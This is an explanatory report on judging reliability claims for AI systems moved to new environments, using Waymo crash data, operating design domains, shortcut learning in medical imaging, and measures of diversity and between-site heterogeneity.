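# Environmental diversity and the reliability of deployed AI: judging claims and setting testing, monitoring and human fallback

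## What a reliability claim says and what makes an environment diverse

The reliability of an AI system is how seldom it fails in use. Developers often measure it in some places and then offer the system in others. For example, a robotaxi company opens in a new city, a hospital buys an alert that a different hospital built, or a shipping line fits a collision-avoidance system to vessels on a new route. Whoever approves the move relies on a reliability claim, which is a statement that the system fails no more often than a given rate, under stated conditions and measured in a stated way.

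Only some of these claims hold up in the new place. One common explanation is that some environments are more varied than others. A car in a city may meet cyclists, road works and a fire engine within the same mile, while a ship in mid-ocean can go for hours without meeting anything. If that explanation is right, claims should fail most often on city streets, in hospitals and on farms, and least often in airways and shipping lanes. To check this, we first have to define what a claim commits its maker to and what "varied" means.

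### The four parts of a claim

Waymo, the leading robotaxi operator in the United States, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.01 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone per million miles, and puts the rate for human drivers in the same areas at 0.21. This comparison depends on a definition of failure, an amount of exposure, an operating domain and an arrangement for human help. The table gives Waymo's figures by area, in crashes per million miles.

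| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Serious injury or death: Waymo | Serious injury or death: human drivers | Any injury: Waymo | Any injury: human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 6.44 |
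| All areas | 271.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

A failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. Waymo's rate rises from 0.01 to 0.67 per million miles, or from 3 crashes to roughly 180 for the same trips, if the count includes every crash with a reported injury, however slight. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police data on human drivers also leave them out. A robotaxi that stops in the wrong place and blocks a street is not counted unless something hits it. The rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with the national figure for crashes would therefore make the fleet look far worse than it is. Definitions can also change over time,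 as in June 2025, when Waymo (2025) refocused its published figures on the most severe outcomes, according to its release notes. If a claim gives a rate without defining failure, whoever makes it can choose the definition after seeing the results, so no result can count against the claim.

**Over what exposure.** Exposure is the amount of use over which someone counts failures, such as miles for a car, patient encounters for a hospital alert, or hours for a ship. The table shows zero serious-injury crashes in both Atlanta and Los Angeles. But Waymo had driven only 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, and drivers crashing at the human rate of 0.22 per million miles would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance. If crashes arrive independently at a steady rate (a Poisson process, which is also the model Waymo uses), the chance that a fleet no safer than the local drivers would have none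 is e^−1.9, or about 15%. In Los Angeles the expected number is 10, and the chance of none is less than 1 in 20,000. Without the mileage, a reader could not tell that the Los Angeles result is much stronger evidence of safety. Waymo gives no separate rate for fatal crashes because it has driven too few miles. Its total also pools several generations of software, so the rate describes those versions together more than the one on the road today.

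**In which operating domain.** The operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets, not freeways, in five metropolitan areas without appreciable snowfall. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised a further limit, that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Suppose a robotaxi slides through a junction on ice and crashes. If the claim states its domain, the crash lies outside it, and reliability on ice would need a separate claim. Otherwise critics will call the crash a refutation, the company will call it irrelevant, and neither can show the other to be wrong.

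**Human help.** Human fallback means the people and procedures that take over or advise when a system cannot go on safely. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a company blog post, about 70 remote agents were on duty at any one time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The agents answer requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and a car's software can use or reject their advice. The published crash rates therefore reflect the cars and the agents together, and cannot show what the rate would be with 35 agents or none. The staffing figure also does not show how often the cars ask for help. Human help can also add risk. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven American operators and reported that all seven said their systems would ignore dangerous advice from a remote agent, but that a federal investigation of an incident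 with a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on this.

The same four parts apply outside driving. Suppose a vendor claims that its alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, "catches 80% of cases". A buyer would need to know whether the 80% includes cases a doctor had already begun treating, how many patient encounters the figure is based on, which wards and patients they came from, and whether a nurse screened the alerts before a doctor saw them.

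### The operating domain and what it leaves out

Of the four parts, the operating domain is the one that describes the environment. The car industry has done the most to standardise this part, which it calls the "operational design domain", or ODD. *J3016* (2021), the vocabulary for automated driving from the engineering society SAE International, defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function". This includes restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. The examples range from narrow to fairly broad. One vehicle works only on a single military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. A truck carries parts from a fenced-off sea port along one fixed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Another system drives on any fully access-controlled freeway,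 provided the traffic is slow, the weather fair and the road in good repair.

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), better known by its number, ISO 34503, supplies the list from which a developer builds such a description. ISO, the international standards body, sorts the attributes under three headings:

- *Scenery* is everything that stays in place, such as road type, lanes, junctions, surfaces and signs. Traffic lights and movable bridges belong here, as do temporary structures.
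- *Environmental conditions* cover temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and also data connectivity.
- *Dynamic elements* are the things that move: other road users, and the vehicle itself.

ISO also distinguishes the ODD, the conditions the designer had in mind, from the "target operational domain", the real conditions where the vehicle will work. It states that in practice no ODD definition will cover everything that occurs in the target domain, so it asks for a clear boundary and a fallback manoeuvre for when the vehicle crosses it. The same scheme applies outside driving. A hospital alert, for example, has fixed surroundings (the record system, the laboratory), background conditions (the season, staffing at night) and other actors (patients and clinicians). This report therefore uses "operating domain" for every sector.

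The list does not show how often each condition occurs. A condition here is one distinguishable kind of situation, such as a night-time road closure. ASAM (2025), an association that sets standards for automotive testing, has released a machine-readable format for ODDs that uses rules to include or exclude conditions. In an earlier concept document, ASAM listed working out how often a given situation arises (its exposure) as a separate task, for a data scientist who already has the ODD.

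The omission matters because a failure rate is an average over conditions. If condition *i* makes up a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of all exposure, and the system fails at rate *r<sub>i</sub>* when it meets that condition, the overall rate is

R = p<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>r<sub>2</sub> + … + p<sub>n</sub>r<sub>n</sub>.

The operating domain determines which conditions appear in the sum, but not the share of each. For example, a car might fail 20 times per million miles around night-time road closures and 0.5 times per million miles everywhere else. In a city where closures make up 1% of its miles, the overall rate is 0.70 failures per million miles. In a city where they make up 5%, it is 1.48. The failure rate more than doubles, even though the car and the list of permitted conditions are the same.

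Real shares are hard to obtain. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for the parts of each county where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for the hour, although crash rates are generally higher late at night, because the public mileage data are available only as annual averages. *Vehicles and automated transport systems* (2022), from the French transport ministry's infrastructure directorate (DGITM), keeps hazards out of the ODD and uses attributes such as road category, speed limit and the presence of pedestrians as "proxies" for exposure to traffic hazards. Such proxies allow a rough ranking of roads but don't provide a number to use in the sum.

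Regulators now have to decide how far to rely on an ODD's list of conditions. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The package includes a draft UN Regulation that counts as adopted unless objections block it within six months, according to the notice the United Nations (2026) sent to member countries. Draft guidance for the new rules, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), covers companies that want to expand into a new area. If the area falls inside the existing ODD, the ODD might need no change, provided the developer has considered the conditions there. If the area has different traffic laws or driving behaviour, the developer would have to amend the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough. This second provision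 exists because an ODD doesn't define how other drivers behave, as WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from an engineering group at the University of Warwick, pointed out. The guidance is sensible as far as it goes, but two cities can have the same listed conditions in very different proportions, and requiring the developer to have "considered" the conditions is a weak way to account for that difference.

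### Four things "heterogeneous" can mean

People who call an environment heterogeneous, or diverse, may mean any of four properties. These often occur together, but each affects a reliability claim differently.

A site is one place of deployment with its own mix of conditions, such as a city, a hospital, a farm or a port. Within-site diversity is the number of different conditions a system meets there and how evenly they occur. A robotaxi in central San Francisco faces high within-site diversity, often in a single trip. More driving in the same city helps with this kind of diversity because the car will eventually meet most of the city's conditions.

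Between-site variation is the extent to which conditions, or the system's performance, differ from one site to the next. More driving in the same city doesn't sample it. Hospitals are the standard example. A sepsis alert built at a large teaching hospital may be moved to a small rural one with older patients, fewer blood tests and different record-keeping habits. Conditions within each hospital might be fairly regular, and the alert could still fail at the new one. Conditions and performance also need not vary together, so a place that is hard for people is not reliably hard for the system. In Waymo's figures, the human rate for any-injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rates in the two cities are close. Waymo's highest rate is in Los Angeles, where the human rate is lower than in San Francisco, Austin or Atlanta.

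*Rare conditions.* A system that helps controllers sequence aircraft may handle years of ordinary traffic before a volcanic ash cloud shuts half of its routes in a morning. Such an event makes up so little of the system's use that it hardly changes an average across conditions, and a test of normal length will probably miss it, but it can still account for a large part of the harm.

*Change over time.* A weeding robot that works one field in April sees bare soil and seedlings. By July the crop has closed over the rows and the weeds are bigger and half hidden, so the robot's spring test results no longer describe its work. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for any difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. The change of season produces one here, just as a move to a new site would.

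A setting can score high on one of these properties and low on another. A chain of identical warehouses varies little between sites, however busy each building is. Air traffic may be regular from day to day and still include severe surprises. A claim that a setting is "diverse" is therefore too vague to test without further detail, and each meaning needs its own numerical measures.

### The hypothesis and its rival

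With those terms in place, the common explanation becomes a statement that could turn out false: *at equal exposure and equal engineering effort, the gap between claimed and observed reliability grows with measured diversity.*

The gap is the observed failure rate divided by the claimed rate, so a gap of 1 means the claim was exact. If the maker of a delivery robot claims 10 failures per thousand hours and its customers see 11, the gap is 1.1. If the maker of a ship's navigation system claims 0.1 and its customers see 0.4, the gap is 4, even though the system fails far less often than the robot. Evidence that robots struggle on busy pavements shows that those pavements are difficult, but it bears on the hypothesis only if the makers claimed the robots would do better.

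Each qualifier guards against a false result. Exposure has to be equal because a claim based on little use can be wrong by chance, as the Atlanta figure could. Engineering effort has to be equal because companies may work hardest where they expect trouble. If a firm spends two years mapping a difficult city and two months mapping an easy one, its claims might be equally good in both, which would hide the effect of diversity. Effort has no agreed unit, and stand-ins such as test miles or engineer-hours are seldom public, so any comparison between sectors will meet the equal-effort condition only roughly.

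"Measured" is the most important word in the hypothesis. Someone has to score a setting's diversity before looking at where the system failed there. Otherwise, any failure could be taken as proof of variety that nobody had noticed, and no result could count against the hypothesis. When diversity is scored in advance, the hypothesis fails if the gaps stay flat or shrink as diversity rises across settings with similar exposure and effort.

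The main rival explanation for the gap is the degree of control over the environment. Control here means the power of an operator or an authority to keep conditions out by fencing a site, licensing everyone who enters, fixing the procedures, or halting work in bad weather. The military base in SAE International's example is a simple environment because somebody guards the gate and allows only daylight runs. On this account, variety does little harm by itself, and reliability claims turn out wrong when conditions can arise that nobody has allowed in.

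Diversity and lack of control are hard to separate as explanations because control usually reduces diversity, so most settings have either high diversity and little control or the opposite. Settings that are high or low in both are more informative. A robot arm in a parcel-sorting hall handles thousands of shapes and materials, but the operator sets the lighting, keeps the public out and can send an odd parcel to a person. A remote desert highway is uneventful for hours, but anyone may drive there, walk across or drop a ladder in the lane. If diversity drives the gap, claims about the sorting hall should be less trustworthy than claims about the highway, and if lack of control drives it, the reverse should be true. The answer also affects spending, since a buyer who thinks diversity is the cause will pay for tests in more conditions, while one who thinks it is lack of control may do better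 to pay for restricting the environment, for example with a fence.

Air traffic and shipping have the least diverse environments in the comparison, but they are uniform only relative to streets, wards and fields. Aircraft still meet thunderstorms, birds and unfamiliar airports, and ships meet fog, crowded straits and small fishing boats without transponders. In busy airspace, controllers direct licensed pilots along agreed routes, so a good record there could come from either uniform conditions or control. On the open sea, conditions vary little for long stretches and nobody directs most of the traffic, so shipping is the better test of whether uniform conditions explain a good record.

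## Working out how a claim could fail in a new place

A test at one site measures the weighted sum R with that site's shares of exposure p<sub>i</sub> and failure rates r<sub>i</sub>. At a new site the shares become q<sub>i</sub> and the rates s<sub>i</sub>, and there may also be conditions that nobody tested, with a total share u and a failure rate v. Subtracting the old sum from the new one gives

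R<sub>new</sub> − R<sub>old</sub> = Σ(q<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>)r<sub>i</sub> + Σq<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>i</sub> − r<sub>i</sub>) + uv.

The three terms correspond to three ways a claim can fail. With *shifted shares*, the system meets familiar conditions in different proportions. With *changed meaning*, a condition looks the same, but the system's failure rate in it changes because the same inputs now call for a different answer. With *untested conditions*, the system meets conditions that the test did not include. The table shows the effect of each one alone on an invented system, in failures per 1,000 hours.

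| Site | Ordinary conditions | Hard condition | Untested condition | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old site | 99% × 1 | 1% × 50 | none | 1.49 |
| Shifted shares | 90% × 1 | 10% × 50 | none | 5.90 |
| Changed meaning | 99% × 3 | 1% × 50 | none | 3.47 |
| Untested conditions | 97% × 1 | 1% × 50 | 2% × 100 | 3.47 |

The last two sites have the same overall rate for different reasons, so an operator cannot tell from the rate alone what to fix. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a way to split a drop in performance along nearly the same lines. In its example, a model that predicts whether people have jobs is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was built, and 61% accurate in Maryland. If Maryland simply has more of the people who were already hard to predict, the developer can reweight the West Virginia data to resemble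 Maryland. If similar people have different chances of employment in the two states, the developer needs new data from Maryland or extra variables. If Maryland has groups that were rare or absent in West Virginia, a survey of those groups may be enough. The method needs some cases with known outcomes from the new site, so an operator still needs to run a trial there and can then use the method to explain the results.

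### Shifted shares

In the table's second row, the hard condition grows from 1% of use to 10%, and the failure rate rises about fourfold with no change to the system. The overall rate is 1 + 49p failures per 1,000 hours, where p is the hard condition's share of use. A maker's claim of "no more than 2 failures per 1,000 hours" would hold until the hard condition passed about 2% of use.

A buyer can do this calculation before the move, given the maker's failure rate for each condition and an estimate of the new site's shares. But the rate for a rare condition usually comes from few hours of testing. Suppose the maker tested for 10,000 hours, of which only 100 were in the hard condition, and saw 5 failures in those 100 hours. That count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16 to 117 per 1,000 hours (a 95% interval). Across that interval, the overall rate at the old site ranges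 only from 1.2 to 2.2 per 1,000 hours, so the uncertainty hardly matters there. At the new site, the hard condition is more common, so the estimate depends more on those 100 hours of data and ranges from 2.5 to 12.6.

An average can also hide a group for whom the system has become much worse. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a search for such groups in which an expert decides in advance how small a group, and how small a drop in performance, is worth finding.

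### Changed meaning

Suppose doctors at one hospital order a lactate test only when they suspect sepsis. A sepsis alert built there can learn to treat the order itself as a sign of illness. At a second hospital, every patient gets the test on admission, so the order is almost no evidence of sepsis. Knowing how often the test is ordered would not reveal this problem.

The alert in this example has learned a shortcut. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) defines shortcut learning as the use of patterns that predict the answer in the training data but have no causal relation to the task. A well-known case appears in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of images were labelled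 as pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from an Indiana hospital network whose data was not used in training.

Much of the pooled score of 0.931 came from recognising the hospital. The same model scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The pooled score can exceed both because it also compares sick patients at one hospital with healthy patients at the other, and a model can rank most of those pairs correctly by identifying the hospital. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. A neural network identified the hospital correctly for over 99.9% of Mount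 Sinai and NIH images, helped by the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image. All the Indiana images came from one hospital network, so signs of origin could not help a model separate sick patients from healthy ones.

Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with pneumonia in 5% overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. With 5% at each hospital, the model scored 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on images from those hospitals and 0.641 on images from Indiana. The two Indiana scores have overlapping margins of error because there were only 39 pneumonia images from Indiana, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is too large to be chance.

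In Indiana, the model trained on both hospitals did at least as well as the models trained on one (0.815, against 0.756 and 0.725), so the study does not show that training on several hospitals is a mistake. But pooling made the claim about performance less reliable, because the test at the training hospitals overstated what the model could do elsewhere. "Correct" also meant something slightly different at each site, because Mount Sinai's labels counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

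Larger models have not removed the problem. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models pretrained on large collections of tissue images, using samples from 34 medical centres, and found weaknesses in every model. The usual training method picks up any difference between images, including how a laboratory stains and scans its slides. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, reports that the models' internal features revealed the hospital of origin with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue. Corrections made after training reduced such errors but did not eliminate them.

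*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that finding a trace of the hospital in a model's features does not prove that the model relies on it. Hospitals also differ in how ill their patients are, so deleting the trace can delete useful information. In *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure in Brain MRI*, Luu and Tuchinov (2026) tried four ways of deleting such traces from eight sets of image features, using 17 collections of brain scans. None of the 32 combinations significantly improved recognition of the scan type in a collection left out of training.

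In driving, too, the same situation can mean different things in different places. In many cities, a driver waiting to turn left at a green light will let oncoming traffic go first, but in Pittsburgh the driver may turn at once, ahead of that traffic, and local drivers expect this. A robotaxi would detect the same junction, light and waiting car in both places but would need to predict different behaviour.

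### Untested conditions

Tests tend to miss rare conditions, and there may be a great many kinds of them. Ed Olson, chief executive of the robotaxi company May Mobility, gives the example of a person walking down the street with a disco ball (Tech Brew, 2026). Statisticians say a distribution has a heavy tail when individually rare events make up a substantial part of the total.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, shows why this limits what testing can achieve. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and the developer tests for a billion miles and fixes whatever turns up.

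- In one world there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The test meets each kind about 10 times. With luck the developer fixes them all.
- In the other there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The test meets about 1% of them. After all the fixes, the car still meets an unsafe surprise every 1.01 million miles.

To halve the risk in the second world, the developer would need about 69 billion miles of testing, or roughly 255 times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026.

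Koopman's figures are assumptions, and nobody knows how heavy the real tail is. The result also depends on each fix curing only one kind of surprise. If each fix cured a family of 100 related kinds, the same billion miles would reveal about 63% of the families, and the distance between surprises would rise to 2.7 million miles. Koopman accepts in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that generalising from observed cases will help, but warns in the more recent *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that retraining may fail to cure even a known case, citing a school district's unsuccessful effort to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. The main point in dispute is therefore how far fixes generalise, which developers are better placed than outsiders to measure.

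The overall rate of surprises in the old city can be estimated even when the tail is heavy. In Koopman's second world, the billion test miles produce about 1,000 surprises, enough to estimate the total rate to within about 6%. A claim about the old city could therefore be accurate even though the developer has seen almost none of the possible surprises. But a new city may have a different tail, and the old city's total puts no limit on it.

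An untested condition can be a new combination of familiar things. Koopman gives the example of a person holding a pole with a stop sign on it. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign. Training data will contain many people, poles and stop signs, but it may not include this combination. An operating domain defined by 20 yes-or-no attributes allows more than a million combinations, so a system can encounter an untested combination without leaving its permitted conditions.

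An untested condition can also affect a whole fleet at once. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, a newsletter article, Koopman considers a power cut that knocks out all of a city's traffic lights. If 98% of vehicles cope, a fleet of 1,000 has 20 in trouble at the same time. The usual statistical model assumes that failures are independent, so it would underestimate the chance of this happening, as would any staffing plan based on it.

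### What the distance between two sites can show

Labelled data, meaning cases for which someone has established the right answer, are expensive. Unlabelled inputs such as raw X-rays or street video are much cheaper. It would be convenient if a buyer could compare the inputs at two sites, find them similar and approve the move. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what such a comparison can guarantee. For a model that gives yes-or-no answers, and leaving out a correction for sample size, their bound is

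error at new site ≤ error at old site + ½d + λ.

The error at the old site is the share of wrong answers there, which the maker can measure.

The distance d measures how different the two sites' inputs are, as far as models of the chosen type can detect. It is twice the largest gap between the sites in how often any two such models disagree. It usually can't be computed exactly, so Ben-David and colleagues approximated it by training a classifier to tell the sites apart. Half of d is then roughly the share of old-site inputs that the classifier identifies correctly, plus the same share for new-site inputs, minus 1. This is 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing and 0.5 if it is right 75% of the time at both sites. At 0.5, the bound can no longer rule out a model that is wrong half the time. The approximation tends to underestimate d, so the true guarantee is weaker still.

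The last term, λ, is the lowest total that any single model can achieve when its error rates at the two sites are added together. It is large when the same input has different right answers at the two sites, because no model can then be right at both. If two hospitals have identical inputs, d is 0. But if 20% of cases have the opposite answer at the second hospital, any model must get each of those cases wrong at one of the hospitals, so λ is at least 0.20. A model that was wrong on 5% of cases at the first hospital, none of them among the reversed ones, will be wrong on 25% at the second. Comparing the hospitals' inputs would not have revealed this increase.

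Estimating λ requires labelled data from the new site. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough labels to estimate it well would have little need for a model from elsewhere. In their experiment, which classified product reviews as positive or negative, they assumed λ was negligible. This was reasonable because a word like "excellent" is praise in a review of either a book or a kettle. There is much less reason to assume that λ is negligible for a new hospital or city street.

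The distance alone therefore doesn't show whether a system will work in a new place. In the pneumonia study, a network correctly identified the source of 95.6% of the Indiana images and more than 99.9% of the others, which makes half the distance about 0.95. At that distance the bound allows almost any error, yet the pneumonia model still did far better than guessing in Indiana. Luu and Tuchinov also found that two sets of features identified a scan's collection almost equally well (95% and 94% accuracy), but that accuracy in recognising the scan type in an unseen collection was 72% with one set and 44% with the other. The model's confidence barely predicted which collections would cause trouble.

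Distance can still help rank candidate sites. In the review experiment, error was higher when the training reviews came from a more distant type of product. But the bound is too coarse for the most demanding claims. A condition that makes up one mile in 100,000 adds at most 0.00001 to half the distance, yet if every such mile ended in a crash, there would be 10 crashes per million miles, about 15 times Waymo's rate for crashes with any injury.

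### A checklist for a proposed move

1. Ask the maker for the failure rate in each condition and the exposure behind it. Estimate the new site's shares and recompute the sum, using the high end of each rate's margin of error. If the result is unacceptable, the risk is shifted shares, and the most useful tests are in the conditions that contribute most to the total.
2. For each important input, find out how it arises at the new site and whether it still points to the same answer. Different equipment, ordering habits, labelling rules or local customs suggest changed meaning. Only labelled cases from the new site can settle the matter.
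3. List the conditions at the new site, and the combinations of ordinary ones, that the test did not include. Add events that would affect every unit at once. These are untested conditions, and each needs a test, a restriction that keeps it out, or a human fallback.
4. For each untested condition, ask whether any system could succeed in it. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, do this in simulation by giving the same task to an independent planner. If the planner finds a safe route and the robot does not, the robot is at fault. If a pallet blocks every route through the warehouse, more training will not help, and somebody has to move the pallet.

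## Measuring how diverse an operating environment is

The checklist for a proposed move begins with the share of the new site's exposure that falls under each condition. An assessor can also use those shares to measure how varied the site is. With unlabelled inputs from a second site, the assessor can compare the two sites, and results from several sites show how much performance varies. Engineers in driving and robotics have also built scores for their own environments.

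### Within one site: the effective number of conditions

A plain count of conditions ignores how common each one is. Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory, takes the shares into account:

H = −(p<sub>1</sub> ln p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + p<sub>n</sub> ln p<sub>n</sub>).

Entropy, H, is calculated from the same shares p<sub>i</sub> as the failure-rate sum. It is 0 when one condition fills all the exposure. For n conditions, it is highest, at ln n, when all are equally common. An entropy of 2.3 is hard for most people to interpret, so it helps to convert it into the "effective number" of conditions, D = e<sup>H</sup>, which is the number of equally common conditions that would have the same entropy.

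| Shares of exposure | Entropy H | Effective number D |
|---|---|---|
| Ten conditions at 10% each | 2.30 | 10 |
| One condition at 91%, nine at 1% each | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| The same site, with the common condition split into ten equal parts | 2.60 | 13.4 |

In the second row, all ten conditions still occur, but the effective number is below two. If a system fails once per 1,000 hours in the common condition and 100 times per 1,000 hours in each of the rare ones, the overall rate is 9.9 failures per 1,000 hours, and the nine rare conditions cause 91% of them. Entropy gives little weight to these conditions, so a low effective number is not a reason to test less.

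The third row shows how much the effective number depends on how the assessor sorts conditions. The site has not changed, but the assessor has divided the common condition more finely, perhaps by time of day, and the effective number has risen eightfold. Splitting a condition with share p into k equal parts adds p ln k to the entropy. Two sites' numbers are therefore comparable only if the assessor sorted both with the same list, and chose that list before seeing where the failures were.

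A short survey also tends to make a site look more uniform than it is. If an assessor samples 100 independent moments at the second site, each 1% condition has a 37% chance of being missed, so on average about three of the nine will be missing. It is sensible to report the number of known conditions and the combined share of the rare ones alongside D.

Entropy measures variety, not difficulty. *Quantifying the Evolutionary Self Structuring of Embodied Cognitive Networks* (2012) describes Lampe and Chatila's version for robots, which divides the floor into squares and takes the entropy of the obstacle density in them. Randomly scattered clutter scores high, but a hall where every square is equally crowded scores 0, the same as an empty one.

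### Between two sites: three ways to compare inputs

With raw inputs from both sites, an assessor can measure how far apart they are without knowing any right answers.

**Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) compares similarities. The analyst chooses a similarity function k(x, y), known as a kernel, which is high when two inputs are alike. A common choice for numerical inputs is exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The measure takes the average similarity of two random inputs from the first site, adds the same average for the second site, and subtracts twice the average for one input from each:

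MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

x and x′ come from the first site, y and y′ come from the second, and E means an average. If the sites are alike, pairs from different sites are on average as similar as pairs from the same site, and the result is 0. A large σ blurs fine differences, while a very small one makes almost all inputs look unlike each other.

**The Wasserstein distance** is the least effort needed to turn one site's inputs into the other's, as if each were a heap of earth to be reshaped. In symbols,

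W(P, Q) = min<sub>γ</sub> E<sub>γ</sub>‖x − y‖,

where P and Q are the two sites' distributions and γ is any way of matching the inputs of one to the inputs of the other. The result has the unit of the input. If every patient at a second hospital is 8 years older than a counterpart at the first, the distance in age is 8 years. If only 1% of patients differ, by 40 years each, it is 0.4 years. With several inputs, somebody has to decide how many years of age count as much as one point of blood pressure. Driving researchers have used this distance to check whether generated test scenarios resemble recorded ones, according to a review by de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*.

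**A classifier** trained to tell the sites apart, which Ben-David and colleagues used to approximate d, can also measure the difference. Its score on inputs kept out of its training is

a = ½ × (share of first-site inputs it gets right + share of second-site inputs it gets right).

A score of ½ means the classifier is guessing, and 2a − 1 is roughly ½d. This method suits images and video, where a good similarity function is hard to write down. Its weakness is that a classifier will use any difference it can find, including harmless ones such as the metal tokens on X-rays.

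The earlier example, in which night-time road closures made up 1% of miles in one city and 5% in the other, shows what all three measures can miss. The only input in this example is whether there is a closure.

| Measure | The two cities | Identical sites | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD (similarity is 1 for the same condition, otherwise 0) | 0.057 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Wasserstein (distance is 1 between different conditions) | 0.04 | 0 | 1 |
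| Best possible classifier | 52% | 50% | 100% |

The cities are nearly the same by every measure, but the car's failure rate in one is more than double its rate in the other. An assessor would need about 2,400 test inputs to distinguish a score of 52% from guessing. The measures show how many inputs differ and by how much, but not which differences cause failures. They also can't detect a change in what an input means, because they don't use the right answers.

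### Across several sites: comparing outcomes

Results from several sites do reflect changed meaning. Suppose a picking robot has worked in k warehouses, and y<sub>i</sub> is its measured success rate in warehouse i. The usual model is

y<sub>i</sub> = μ + u<sub>i</sub> + e<sub>i</sub>,

where μ is the average over all warehouses, u<sub>i</sub> is the true difference of warehouse i from that average, and e<sub>i</sub> is chance error from a limited test. The between-site variance, τ², is the variance of u<sub>i</sub>. If every test has the same error variance v, an assessor can estimate τ² by taking the variance of the measured rates and subtracting v. The square root, τ, is easier to interpret, because it has the same unit as the success rate.

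Many studies report the I-squared statistic instead. It is the share of the total variation that comes from real differences between sites:

I² = τ² / (τ² + v).

Analysts compute I² from Q = Σ(y<sub>i</sub> − ȳ)²/v<sub>i</sub>, where ȳ is an average that gives more weight to precise results. If the sites did not differ, Q would average k − 1, so I² is (Q − (k − 1))/Q, or 0 if that is negative.

I² depends heavily on the size of the tests. If τ is 3 percentage points and each warehouse's result has a standard error of 9 points, I² is 9/(9 + 81), or 10%. If larger tests cut the standard error to 3 points, I² rises to 50%, and at 0.3 points it is 99%, even though the warehouses differ by the same amount in all three cases. Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008) showed this in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead* by simulating ever-larger versions of the trials in a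 real meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of others. Their estimates of τ² stayed the same on average while I² rose to nearly 100%, and they found a similar pattern across 157 meta-analyses.

AI systems often handle thousands of cases per site, so an I² of 98% may reflect the sample size more than differences between sites. *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity* finds no theoretical justification for fixed cut-offs such as 50%. I² is also unreliable when there are few sites. *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* cites median counts of 3 to 7 studies per meta-analysis in the Cochrane Library, a large collection of medical reviews. *Extending the I-squared statistic to describe treatment effect heterogeneity* applies I² to the centres of a single trial and reports the same bias, though classing heterogeneity broadly as low, medium or high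 can still be valid.

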